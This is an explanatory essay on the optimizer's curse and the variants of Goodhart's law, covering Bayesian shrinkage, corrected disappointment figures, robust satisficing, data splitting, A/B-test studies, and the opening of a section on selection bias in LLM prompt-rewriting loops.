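# The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law: when Bayesian correction works and when it does not

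## Estimates, proxies and the kinds of Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that occurs when someone estimates the value of several options with some error and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that option is worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a decision analysis article, and showed that it arises without dishonesty or wishful thinking, even when every estimate is unbiased. Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is the broader observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people start optimizing it. The optimizer's curse is the simplest form of Goodhart's law, and Bayesian statistics offers a standard remedy for it. It is much harder to determine how well that remedy works for the other forms.

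A town council is choosing between three flood defence schemes. Unknown to anyone, each would bring benefits of exactly 10 million. The engineers are honest, and their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 million. The council picks the scheme with the highest estimate. For three equally good options, Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the article, put the average gap between the winning estimate and the truth at 0.85 standard deviations. The winning estimate will therefore average 10.85 million, but the council will get 10 million. This average gap is called the expected disappointment. It arises without any mistake in the estimating, because the council cannot see the errors and tends to pick the scheme whose benefits were most overestimated.

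The gap narrows when the options' true values are further apart, because the choice then depends more on those values and less on luck. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and when they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. (The 2006 article printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.) The winner's curse in bidding is closely related. The contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid is often the one who most underestimated the cost.

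### The terms

An option's true value is what it is worth to the chooser. If chance plays a part, this is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Smith and Winkler think of true value as the figure an analysis with unlimited time and money would reach, and of an estimate as the figure the chooser can reach with the time and money available. If the council builds the right wall and a freak storm overtops it in the first year, that is due to bad luck rather than the optimizer's curse.

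An estimate is unbiased if many independent estimates of the same option would average out to its true value. This property holds for an option that the chooser names in advance, but not for one picked because its estimate was high. The optimizer's curse is that an estimate selected this way tends to exceed the option's true value.

Before the engineers report, the council may already have some idea of what flood schemes deliver, perhaps from the records of other towns. The average of that belief is the prior mean. Once the report arrives, the council can use Bayes' rule to revise its belief in light of the engineers' estimate. The average of the revised belief is the posterior mean. If the prior belief and the estimate's error are both bell-shaped, the posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the estimate, and the noisier the estimate, the closer it lies to the prior mean. Statisticians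 call this pull toward the prior mean shrinkage.

A proxy is a measurable score that someone optimizes in place of the true value. Neth gives several examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citations for good research. Neth points out that a proxy may leave out some of the things that matter, include them all but with the wrong weights, or measure something else that correlates with what matters. The engineers' estimates are also a proxy, but an unusual one because their only flaw is random error.

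### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem independently and before Goodhart. Campbell's version is that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will try to distort it.

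These sayings cover several mechanisms. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of them in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave them formal models. In these models, each possible state *s* of a system has a true value *G(s)*, which the person in charge cannot see, and a proxy score *M(s)*, which that person can see. The person in charge allows only states that score at least a threshold *c*, and optimizes harder by raising *c*.

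Regressional Goodhart has the simplest model:

*M* = *G* + noise

A state with a very high score probably has a high true value, but its score probably also includes a lot of positive noise. Suppose that true value and noise are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. Each then accounts, on average, for half the score, so a score of 2 corresponds to an average true value of 1, and a score of 4 to an average true value of 2. The gap between score and true value grows with the score, but so does true value, so a chooser who faces only this problem still does best, on average, by taking the highest score. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) equate regressional Goodhart with the optimizer's curse. Their example is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is correlated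 with ability, but the team will be disappointed if it expects its very tall recruits to be as exceptional at basketball as they are in height.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to calling this a Goodhart effect, because it doesn't feel like anything the original law was about and a definition wide enough to include it would be very wide. The objection has some force. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, but in the example just given that relationship holds, since true value averages half the score at every level. The only mistake is to take the score at face value. Still, the gap between score and true value comes only from selection, which is reason enough to treat this case as the baseline for the rest.

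In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds because optimization pushes the system into states unlike those in which anyone observed the two together. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

In one case, the model is too simple. The proxy equals the goal plus a leftover term that is small wherever people have looked and large elsewhere. Suppose a dose *d* of fertilizer has a benefit of *d* − *d*²/100, and a gardener has only tried doses up to 5. In that range the squared term is at most 0.25, so the gardener reasonably drops it and uses *d* as the proxy. Adding fertilizer helps less and less up to a dose of 50, after which the benefit starts to fall. At 100 the proxy predicts a benefit of 100 but the actual benefit is zero, and higher doses do harm. The same formula applies at every dose, so sufficiently careful measurement at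 low doses would have revealed the missing term.

The other is a change of regime. Here the correct rule differs on the two sides of some threshold *a*:

*G* = *M* + *x* where *M* ≤ *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* where *M* > *a*

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with wind. An instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so even a relationship between measured wind speed and damage that was learned well from ordinary days doesn't hold at the top of the scale. In other cases the instrument is accurate but the wind itself behaves differently. Wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Better measurement below the threshold doesn't help in a case like this, because even a perfect record of low-altitude wind may contain no sign of what happens higher up. The gardener,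 by contrast, could have found the squared term by being more careful.

The remaining two kinds are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy without changing what made it correlate with the goal, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims exploits the proxy, as in the possibly legendary story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

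Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If that is roughly right, it will be hard to learn about the later kinds from the earlier ones. Regressional error appears under even the mildest selection, where people can measure it and allow for it, but extremal failure may show no sign until the optimizer is strong enough to reach unfamiliar cases.

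### What it would mean to beat the curse

Manheim and Garrabrant write of regressional Goodhart that "it cannot be avoided". Whatever measure one picks, if it is inexact, it will part from the goal at the top end. Demski and Garrabrant call the same thing seemingly the easiest form to beat, and their recipe is "just use Bayes". Garrabrant had a hand in both papers, so a plain contradiction would be odd. The two claims turn out to be about different things, and it helps to split "beating" the curse into three questions:

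1. Does the correction make the forecast right on average?
2. Does it change which option the chooser picks?
3. Does it recover the value that perfect information would have secured?

The Bayesian correction fixes the forecast, as its advocates say, provided that the prior is right. The method comes from Smith and Winkler, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) brought it to a wider audience. It consists of setting a prior for the true values, applying Bayes' rule to each estimate, and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. A posterior mean is the average true value of all the options that would have produced such an estimate, including the lucky ones, so choosing the highest does not make the forecast too high on average. A council that knows that schemes of this sort are worth about 10 million will treat an estimate of 10.85 million as a value close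 to 10 million.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman says the curse is an over-optimistic valuation, not a bad decision. He describes a decision tree in which chance first puts the chooser in one of several situations, and the chooser then takes whichever of two options has the higher estimated payoff. Those choices may be sensible, but averaging the winning estimates overstates the value of the whole tree.

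Overestimates do more harm than that suggests, because people use valuations to make further decisions. If a flood scheme costs 10.4 million, a council that believes the estimate of 10.85 million will build it and lose 0.4 million. Shrinking the estimate would prevent this loss, because the council would see that the scheme is worth less than it costs.

The correction doesn't always change the choice. If every option has the same prior and every estimate has the same bell-shaped noise, shrinkage pulls all the estimates toward the same point by the same fraction. Their order stays the same, so the chooser picks the same scheme but with a more realistic estimate of its value. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a thorough survey values one scheme at 11 million and a rough sketch values another at 12 million. With a prior mean of 10 million, shrinkage might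 lower the first estimate to 10.8 million and the second to 10.4 million, in which case the council should build the first scheme.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme case, in which the noise has an odd shape. True values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is the true value plus 10 or minus 10, with even odds. If one option scores 11.5 and another scores −8, a naive chooser takes the first. But a true value of 21.5 is effectively impossible, so the first option must be worth 1.5 with 10 added. By the same reasoning, the second must be worth 2 with 10 subtracted. Bayes' rule removes nearly all the noise, and the chooser takes the second option. With just two options, the Bayesian method doubles the average true value of the chosen option, from about 0.28 to about 0.56.

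Such cases depend on the noise having a structure that the chooser knows. Ordinary bell-shaped noise has no such structure to exploit, and the Bayesian has only the same scores as everyone else. If the flood schemes are worth 9, 10 and 11 million, with the same errors as before, the council will pick the best one 73% of the time by Smith and Winkler's figures. If it starts with the same prior for all three, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so it will still pick the best one 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases it loses at least 1 million compared with a council that knew the true values, an average loss of at least 0.27 million over all cases. Only another survey, or a better one, could reduce that loss. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes the same point about an ideal Bayesian agent, whose choice is the best available given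 what it knows but may still turn out badly.

This resolves the contradiction. Manheim and Garrabrant are right that every inexact measure stops tracking its goal at high enough values, and the value lost by picking the wrong option is not recovered. But a chooser with a good prior need not be predictably disappointed, as Demski and Garrabrant correctly argue.

But a good prior is hard to get. Demski and Garrabrant themselves warn that the Bayesian calculation is often too hard to carry out, and that its answer can be trusted only under realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. Demski later concluded, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, that Bayesian correction does not fully solve even regressional Goodhart.

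In principle, the same method applies to extremal Goodhart. A gardener who gave some credence to a squared term, or an engineer who allowed for a different rule above the threshold, would mark down the extreme options accordingly. But here the correction must come almost entirely from the prior, because the data come from a different range than the extreme options. If the prior leaves out the possibility that matters, the forecast will be wrong and the choice may be worse than a modest one would have been. Demski and Garrabrant also worry that a strong optimizer, because it searches for proposals that look good according to the prior, will tend to find the places where the prior is mistaken. They doubt that human judgment could be trusted under those conditions, and they expect the difficulty to remain even for a machine whose judgments about value matched a human's perfectly.

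## Choosing the investment with the highest estimate

A firm with money for one project will usually have its analysts estimate the value of each candidate, then fund the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler wrote *The optimizer’s curse* with this situation in mind, and it is about as favourable to the Bayesian correction as any setting will be. There are only a few options, nobody is manipulating the estimates, and the firm may have records of similar projects to learn from. Any problems with the correction here are likely to be worse elsewhere.

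*The optimizer's curse* cites several forerunners of Smith and Winkler's work. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote about companies bidding for oil leases, another setting for the winner's curse. Brown published a note in 1974 on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital investment projects. In 1984 Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision turns out to be worth and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler adopted the phrase and added a general theorem and a remedy. Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu worked on the same problem independently and published "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" a year after Smith and Winkler. By his count only three papers have cited it, which he attributes partly to the title.

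### Why the winner disappoints

Write *μ* for a project's true value and *V* for its estimate. Let *i* be the project the firm picks because its estimate is the highest, and let *j* be the project that is truly best. Then

*V*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ ≥ *V*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ ≥ *V*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ

The left-hand side is the firm's disappointment. The first inequality holds because project *j* is the best, so *μ*ⱼ is at least as large as *μ*ᵢ. The second holds because the firm picked *i* for its high estimate, so *V*ᵢ is at least as large as *V*ⱼ. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of project *j*. Which project is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so this error averages zero, as it would for any project named in advance. The disappointment is never smaller than this error, so its average cannot be negative. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, the average is zero only if the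 firm is certain to pick the best project.

The proof requires only that the errors average zero for each project. They need not follow a bell curve, be independent of one another or be equally large.

How large the disappointment is depends on the details. The simplest case is two projects of equal true value, whose errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The firm gets the larger of the two errors, which equals

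(*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2 + |*e*₁ − *e*₂|/2

The first part averages zero. In the second part, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of 1.41*σ*. Because this difference is bell-shaped, its average size, ignoring its sign, is 0.80 times its standard deviation. The expected disappointment is therefore half of 0.80 × 1.41*σ*, or 0.56*σ*.

When the projects are equally good, the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.85*σ* with three projects, 1.03*σ* with four and 1.54*σ* with ten, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the error in each estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about two standard deviations for thirty. Each extra project adds less than the one before, but with a long list of candidates the winning estimate is still very unreliable at face value. Ben-Haim (2019) explains why in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The highest of several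 estimates falls below a given figure only if all of them do. When the projects are equally good, each estimate has an even chance of falling below the truth, so the chance that the winning estimate is *not* too high is one in eight for three projects and one in 1,024 for ten.

Equal projects are the worst case. For three projects whose true values are evenly spaced, Smith and Winkler give these figures, with both the gap and the disappointment measured in standard deviations of the error:

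| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These are the corrected figures. For a gap of 2, the original article gave 0.05 instead of 0.21, and the faulty table still circulates, for instance in Ben-Haim's lecture notes. At that gap the firm picks the right project more than nine times in ten, but it still overestimates the project it picks by a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The original figures would wrongly suggest that a firm with moderately different projects can ignore the curse.

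These figures all assume independent errors, but in practice the estimates often share an input. Smith and Winkler mention research strategies that all depend on the same chance of technical success, and ways of developing an oil field that all depend on how much oil is there. If the shared input is too high, every estimate is too high, and the error gives no project an advantage over the others.

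Suppose two projects are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 million too high or 1 million too low. If the errors are independent, both estimates are too low a quarter of the time. The rest of the time at least one is too high, and the firm picks one that is too high. The average overestimate is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 million. If the two errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the average overestimate is zero. If they are always opposite, one estimate is always too high and the firm picks it, so the average overestimate is 1 million. With bell-shaped errors and a correlation of *ρ*, the earlier calculation for two projects gives an average overestimate of 0.56*σ* × √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.75 makes it half as large as it would be with independent errors.

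An error common to all the estimates can still cause disappointment when the firm can decline every project. Suppose every project is worth exactly nothing and the estimates all share the same error. The firm invests when that error is positive and stays out when it is negative. It therefore selects for positive errors, and its expected disappointment is 0.40*σ*. Similarly, an oil company that develops a field only when its geologists are optimistic should discount their estimates, even if their optimism applies equally to every way of developing the field.

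### Shrinking the estimates

Unbiased estimates for a project average out to its true value. But the firm has only an estimate, so it needs to know the average true value of projects with similar estimates.

To work this out the firm needs a prior. Suppose it knows from long experience that the true values of such projects follow a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *s*², and that the errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance *σ*². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value *μ*, given the estimate *V*, is proportional to

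exp(−(*μ* − *m*)²/2*s*²) × exp(−(*V* − *μ*)²/2*σ*²)

The first factor is small when *μ* is far from what the firm expected, and the second is small when *μ* is far from the estimate. The product is another bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak, which is where the two pulls balance:

(*μ* − *m*)/*s*² = (*V* − *μ*)/*σ*²

Solving for *μ* gives the posterior mean:

*m* + (*s*²/(*s*² + *σ*²)) × (*V* − *m*)

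The firm moves each estimate toward the prior mean, keeping only a fraction of the distance between them. That fraction is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between projects. If the analysts were perfect, it would be 1, and the firm would use their estimates unchanged. If the projects hardly differed, or the analysts were guessing, it would be close to 0.

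If the firm now picks the project with the highest posterior mean, the optimizer's curse does not recur. The estimates determine which project the firm picks, and the average true value of that project, given all the estimates, is by definition its posterior mean. The expected gap between the project's posterior mean and its true value is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, and so it is zero on average. Learning that a project won adds nothing to what the firm knew about it, because the firm chose it using only information that the posterior mean had already taken into account.

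Choosing the project with the highest posterior mean also gives the firm at least as much true value, on average, as choosing the one with the highest raw estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof and notes that Smith and Winkler do not explicitly address the question. For any set of estimates, a project's expected true value is its posterior mean, so choosing the highest posterior mean does at least as well, on average, as any other rule based on the same estimates.

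How much this correction helps depends on the case. For example, a firm might be choosing among three projects whose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 million, using estimates with errors of the same size. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 1.41 million, and the highest of the three averages 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.20 million. The correction halves each estimate, so the highest now averages 0.60 million, which is also the average true value of the chosen project. The forecast is now right on average, but halving all three estimates doesn't change their order, so the firm picks the same project as before. With perfect information it would pick a project worth 0.85 million on average, so the correction doesn't recover the 0.25 million lost to estimation error.

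Better estimates would recover some of it. If the firm paid for four times as much data, the standard deviation of the errors would fall to half a million, and the chosen project would be worth 0.76 million on average. The extra data is therefore worth up to 0.16 million to the firm. A firm that took its estimates at face value would believe it was already getting 1.20 million, and might see no reason to pay for more data.

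Shrinkage can change which investment a firm should choose when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 4. An analyst values a speculative project at 6, with an error variance of 16, and an established one at 3, with an error variance of 1. The fraction of the estimate to keep is 4/(4 + 16) for the speculative project, which shrinks its estimate to 1.2. The fraction is 4/(4 + 1) for the established project, which shrinks its estimate to 2.4, so the firm should prefer it. The speculative project would have needed an initial estimate of 12 to match the established one.

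A firm that ranks projects by raw estimates will therefore tend to fund the ones it knows least about. Suppose it faces many pairs of projects like these two. If it always picks the higher raw estimate, it expects 1.99 on average but gets 0.64. If it picks the higher posterior mean, it both expects and gets 0.80 on average. With perfect information, it would get 1.13. Using the posterior mean removes all of the average disappointment and about a third of the loss from picking the wrong project.

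Differences in the prior can have the same effect. If two proposals have equally good estimates, but one is of a kind that has usually done badly for the firm, its posterior mean will be lower. Many executives do something like this by instinct. Smith and Winkler call the Bayesian method "disciplined skepticism" in *The optimizer's curse*.

### Where the prior comes from

The proof that shrinkage removes the disappointment averages over the possible true values twice. The firm computes one average, the posterior mean, using its own prior. The other average is over the distribution that the projects actually come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* calls this a "subtle sleight-of-hand", because the two averages agree only if the firm's prior matches that distribution.

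The earlier example with three projects shows what happens when the firm's prior doesn't match the true distribution of values. The true values have a standard deviation of 1 million. If the firm believes it is 3 million, it will keep nine tenths of each estimate, forecast 1.08 million for the winner, and get 0.60 million. The correction removes only a fifth of its disappointment. If the firm believes the standard deviation is half a million, it will forecast only 0.24 million. It would then turn down a typical winner that cost 0.40 million to build, even though the project would be worth 0.60 million. A mistake about the prior mean does similar damage. If the firm expects such projects to be worth 1 million on average when they are really worth nothing on average, it will forecast 1.10 million for the winner.

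The firm picks the same project in all of these cases because the estimates are equally noisy. If some estimates are noisier than others, a wrong prior can also lead the firm to pick the wrong project.

The wider the prior, the less the firm shrinks its estimates, and with a very wide prior it in effect takes them at face value. The theorem still implies that the firm will not be disappointed. This is possible because, if projects really did differ that much, errors would rarely decide which one had the highest estimate, and there would be little disappointment to remove. With a true standard deviation of 3 million in the example, even a firm that made no correction would overestimate the winner by only 0.27 million. A wide prior therefore expresses a strong belief that the estimates are accurate enough to tell the projects apart, and is not a cautious or neutral choice here. *Crossvalidation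 and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that most people's priors are probably too wide, because they reflect ignorance rather than real variety, and that some of the curse will therefore remain after the correction.

Statisticians also disagree about whether a Bayesian has to allow for selection. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) traces the view that no allowance is needed to a 1994 paper by Dawid. On this view, the posterior already takes account of the data, so it makes no difference that someone picked the option because of the data. The proof given above is an instance of this reasoning. A classical statistician would correct for the fact that a project came first out of ten, whereas a Bayesian uses the same formula as if it had been the only candidate. The Bayesian therefore depends entirely on the prior to avoid the curse.

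Mudd and colleagues add that Dawid's conclusion depends on how the selection works. If a company tests many different product changes and keeps the best, each estimate has its own true value, and no further adjustment is needed. But suppose the company tests a single change many times and looks only at the tests that pass, meaning those with estimates more than 1.64 standard errors above zero. If the change does nothing, the passing estimates will still average about 2.06 standard errors above zero. As they accumulate, they will outweigh any reasonable prior, and the company will become sure of an effect that doesn't exist. A Bayesian can avoid this error by using all the tests or, if only the passing ones are available, by modeling how they were selected.

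The usual advice is that the firm should learn its priors from data. In a hierarchical model, the firm treats the mean and spread of the true values as unknown, gives them priors of their own, and updates those priors using the estimates for all the projects. Smith and Winkler use such a model, as do Gelman and his co-authors. Each estimate then shrinks toward a weighted average of the mean the firm expected beforehand and the mean of the estimates it has received. Empirical Bayes is a shortcut in which the firm calculates the mean and spread from the data and then treats them as known.

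*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a version simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose two options have estimates of 12 and 8, each with an error variance of 4. If the options were really equal, the squared gap between the estimates would average 8. The actual squared gap is 16, and half of the excess, 4, is the estimated variance of the true values. Since this equals the error variance, each estimate keeps half its distance from their average of 10, so the estimates become 11 and 9. If the original estimates had been 11 and 9, the squared gap would have been 4, less than noise alone would produce on average. The method would then estimate the variance of the true values as zero and value both options at 10.

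A small change in the data has made the difference between moderate and total shrinkage, which is why Berman and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable with few options. They also note that it can undervalue an option that is far better than the rest. The method assumes that the options are related, so that each estimate is evidence about the others. That may not be true for a firm choosing between a warehouse, a patent and a film.

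Christian Smith (not the decision analyst of the same surname) pressed the objection further in a 2019 essay on the optimizer's curse and "wrong-way reductions". A wrong-way reduction replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Comparing very different charities is a messy problem. Beginning with the correct prior over the value of all charitable programmes turns it into a tidy mathematical problem, but nobody knows how to find that prior. Smith recommended, among other things, working with several models instead of trusting one.

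Defenders of the Bayesian method reply that people with different priors will get different answers, and that this doesn't mean they have failed to deal with the curse. They are right in the sense that someone who applies the method correctly has no reason, given their own prior, to expect disappointment. But firms want to avoid actual disappointment, and that requires a prior that is roughly true as well as sincerely held.

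The firm may not need to know the prior exactly. It can vary the prior and see whether its decision changes, which is close to Smith's own advice. In the example with the speculative project valued at 6 and the established one at 3, and a prior mean of 0, the established project remains the better choice for any prior standard deviation below about 3.7. The firm assumed 2, so it has room for error. The prior mean matters more. With the standard deviation held at 2, the two projects are equally good when the prior mean is 2, and above that the speculative one is better. The firm can therefore set aside the exact shape of its prior and ask whether projects of this kind are typically worth more or less than 2, which it may need to research.

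Ben-Haim would rather do without the prior. He accepts that Smith and Winkler's solution removes the curse, and asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from. His alternative is robust satisficing. The firm decides on the lowest value it would accept, and then asks how wrong each estimate could be before the project fell short of it. For a single project, the robustness is

(estimate − required value) / scale of the error

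and the firm picks the project for which this is highest. Apply this to the same two projects, using the standard deviations of 4 and 1 as the scales. If the firm requires a value of 1, the speculative project has a robustness of (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25 and the established one (3 − 1)/1 = 2, so the firm takes the established one. If it requires 2.5, the figures are 0.875 and 0.5, and it takes the speculative one. That seems sensible. A firm that needs a great deal has to gamble on the project that might deliver it.

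Robust satisficing needs no prior, and it penalizes noisy estimates, so it avoids one of the worst effects of naive ranking. But it doesn't remove the curse, because it measures robustness from the raw estimate. Suppose ten projects are all worth nothing, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the firm requires a value of 0.5. The winning estimate will average 1.54, so the winner will seem to exceed the requirement by just over one standard deviation, although none of the projects meets it. Robust satisficing may be a good way to choose when the firm has no idea what such projects are usually worth, but it doesn't give an unbiased forecast of what the firm will get.

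The firm can get an unbiased forecast without a prior by using fresh data. It makes two independent estimates of every project, picks the winner by one set, and forecasts its value by the other. The errors in the second set didn't affect the selection, so they average zero for the winner, as they do for the other projects. Data scientists do this when they choose among prediction models using one part of their data and test the chosen model on the rest. Van Hasselt used the same idea to fix Q-learning, a method by which a program learns the value of its possible actions through trial and error. The original algorithm repeatedly treats the highest of its current estimates as accurate, which pushes its estimates upward. His version, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the best action and the other to value it.

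Splitting the data leaves the firm with less information when it chooses. In the example with three projects, if the firm splits its data in half, an estimate from either half has twice the error variance of one from all the data. The project it picks is then worth 0.49 million on average instead of 0.60 million. The firm gives up an average of 0.11 million for a forecast it can trust without knowing anything about projects in general.

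### What happens in online experiments

Large internet companies are in a much better position than a firm choosing a single investment. They run A/B tests, in which they show a change to a random group of users and compare the results with those of a group that didn't get it. They launch the changes that do well, and often find that the gains are smaller than the tests indicated. But they can estimate the prior from the results of thousands of past tests.

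Such a prior can shrink an estimate greatly. Suppose the effects of past changes to a website average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. A test of a new change estimates a gain of 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.2%. The estimate is two and a half standard errors above zero, which would usually count as a clear success. But only a fifth of the variation among such estimates comes from real effects, so the best guess is a gain of 0.1%. If the change costs the equivalent of 0.2% to build and maintain, the company should drop it. As with the flood scheme that cost 10.4 million, shrinkage affects the decision because the company compares the gain with a cost.

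Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, start from this kind of shrinkage, which they call global because every test shares one prior. They set the prior mean to zero and estimate the prior variance *τ* from a selection of past experiments. Their worry is that a few changes have effects far larger than a bell curve would allow, and that global shrinkage would cut these down along with the flukes. Their Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage therefore gives each test its own prior variance, which grows with the size of its estimate:

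(estimate² + *τ*)/4

If *τ* and the error variance are both 1, global shrinkage halves every estimate. The hybrid method turns an estimate of 1 into 0.33, an estimate of 2 into 1.11, and an estimate of 6 into 5.41. It shrinks small estimates more than global shrinkage does, and large ones much less. The amount it subtracts approaches zero as the estimate grows.

This prior is strange because it depends on the estimate it is supposed to correct, and the theorem about zero disappointment doesn't cover it. It also assumes that very large estimates come from very large effects. When measurement errors are occasionally enormous, the largest estimates deserve the most suspicion.

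The team first tried the methods on simulated experiments, in which they knew the true effects. They kept only the experiments that passed a standard significance test. When the prior was right, the errors of global shrinkage centred on zero in a run of 10,000 experiments, while the raw estimates were consistently too high. No method should beat global shrinkage in this setting, and the hybrid method did not. The team also tested two cases in which the prior was wrong. As the true average effect moved away from the assumed zero, global shrinkage got worse and the raw estimates got better. When large effects were common enough, global shrinkage did worse than no correction at all. The hybrid method beat the raw estimates in both cases.

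They also simulated a company that launches a change only if it does well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but then analyses only revenue, so the analysis leaves out information used in the selection. Global shrinkage became less accurate as the true effects on the two measures became more correlated, though it still had less bias and a smaller squared error than the raw estimates. The hybrid method had less bias than global shrinkage at high correlations but a larger squared error.

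To test the methods on real data, they took 167 experiments from several parts of Meta's business, each with about 940 experimental units (a unit can be a whole cluster of users or advertisers). Meta had repeated each experiment on a new sample, so the team could compare each method's estimate with the repeat's result. The average absolute error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for global shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 for the hybrid method (21% lower).

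This is decent evidence that shrinkage works in practice, since the repeats are new data that none of the methods had used. The true improvement is probably larger than these percentages suggest, because the repeats are noisy too and even a perfect estimate would not have matched them exactly. But the team was testing its own method on its own company's data, and the article gives no margin of error for the difference between the two kinds of shrinkage. I am more confident that shrinking is better than not shrinking than that one kind of shrinkage is better than the other.

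Better estimates need not mean better choices. Berman and colleagues separate the two with a simple identity. The disappointment splits exactly into two parts:

(*V*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) = (*V*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ) + (*μ*ⱼ − *μ*ᵢ)

The last term is the regret, the value the company loses by not picking the best option. A correction can reduce the regret only if it changes which option the company picks.

They compared nine kinds of correction in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants, running each set-up 20,000 times. No method was best for every purpose. When the two options were nearly equal, cross-fitting gave the least biased forecasts. It splits the data in half, uses one half to pick the winner and the other to estimate the winner's value, then swaps the halves and repeats. When one option was clearly better, the raw estimate did best, because there was little bias to remove and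 the corrections mostly added noise.

Picking the highest raw estimate gave the lowest regret throughout, and splitting the data increased regret. With 100 participants divided equally between the two options and a true difference of half a standard deviation in the outcome, a company that uses all the data picks the worse option 0.6% of the time, by their formula. Using only half the data to pick the winner raises that to 3.9%.

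Berman and colleagues then matched the simulation to records from Optimizely, a commercial platform for A/B tests. Visitors converted (bought something, for example) 63.3% of the time, 82% of the options had no effect, and each experiment had 5,700 visitors split among two to ten options. Bayesian shrinkage had the smallest squared error when there were few options, but a correction based on resampling the data did better as the number grew. The raw estimates again gave the lowest regret, whatever the number of options.

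This doesn't contradict the results from Meta, which concerned how closely an estimate matched a repeat of the experiment. Shrinkage could still improve choices in other settings. Berman and colleagues gave every option in an experiment the same number of visitors, so the estimates were about equally noisy and shrinkage was unlikely to reorder them much. A company that compares a small pilot with a large trial has estimates that differ more in noise, like the firm with the speculative project and the established one, so shrinkage could change which option ranks first.

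Correcting the forecast can prevent a good decision. Suppose a company has a well-tested web page and will replace it only if it is confident that a new version is better. Many corrections make the estimate less biased but more variable, and the extra variability can leave the company too uncertain to replace the old page, even though the new one may well be worth launching.

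## Language models that keep their best-scoring rewrite

Some language model systems revise their own instructions in a loop, repeatedly proposing a change, scoring the new version on the same few test questions, and keeping it if it beats the current one. A company that tests a new web page, by contrast, usually makes one decision per test, on new visitors. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied how repeated selection on the same questions affects the scores. They also tested the instructions on 600 held-out questions, which played no part in the selection, to compare the progress recorded in a loop's logs with its real progress.

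### How the loop works

The main experiments used two small models from the Qwen family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model both answers the questions and rewrites the instruction. The instruction starts as a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model receives the current instruction, a description of the task and four examples of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores each version on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions. The best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance, and ran the loop for 20 rounds.

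The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they seek (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

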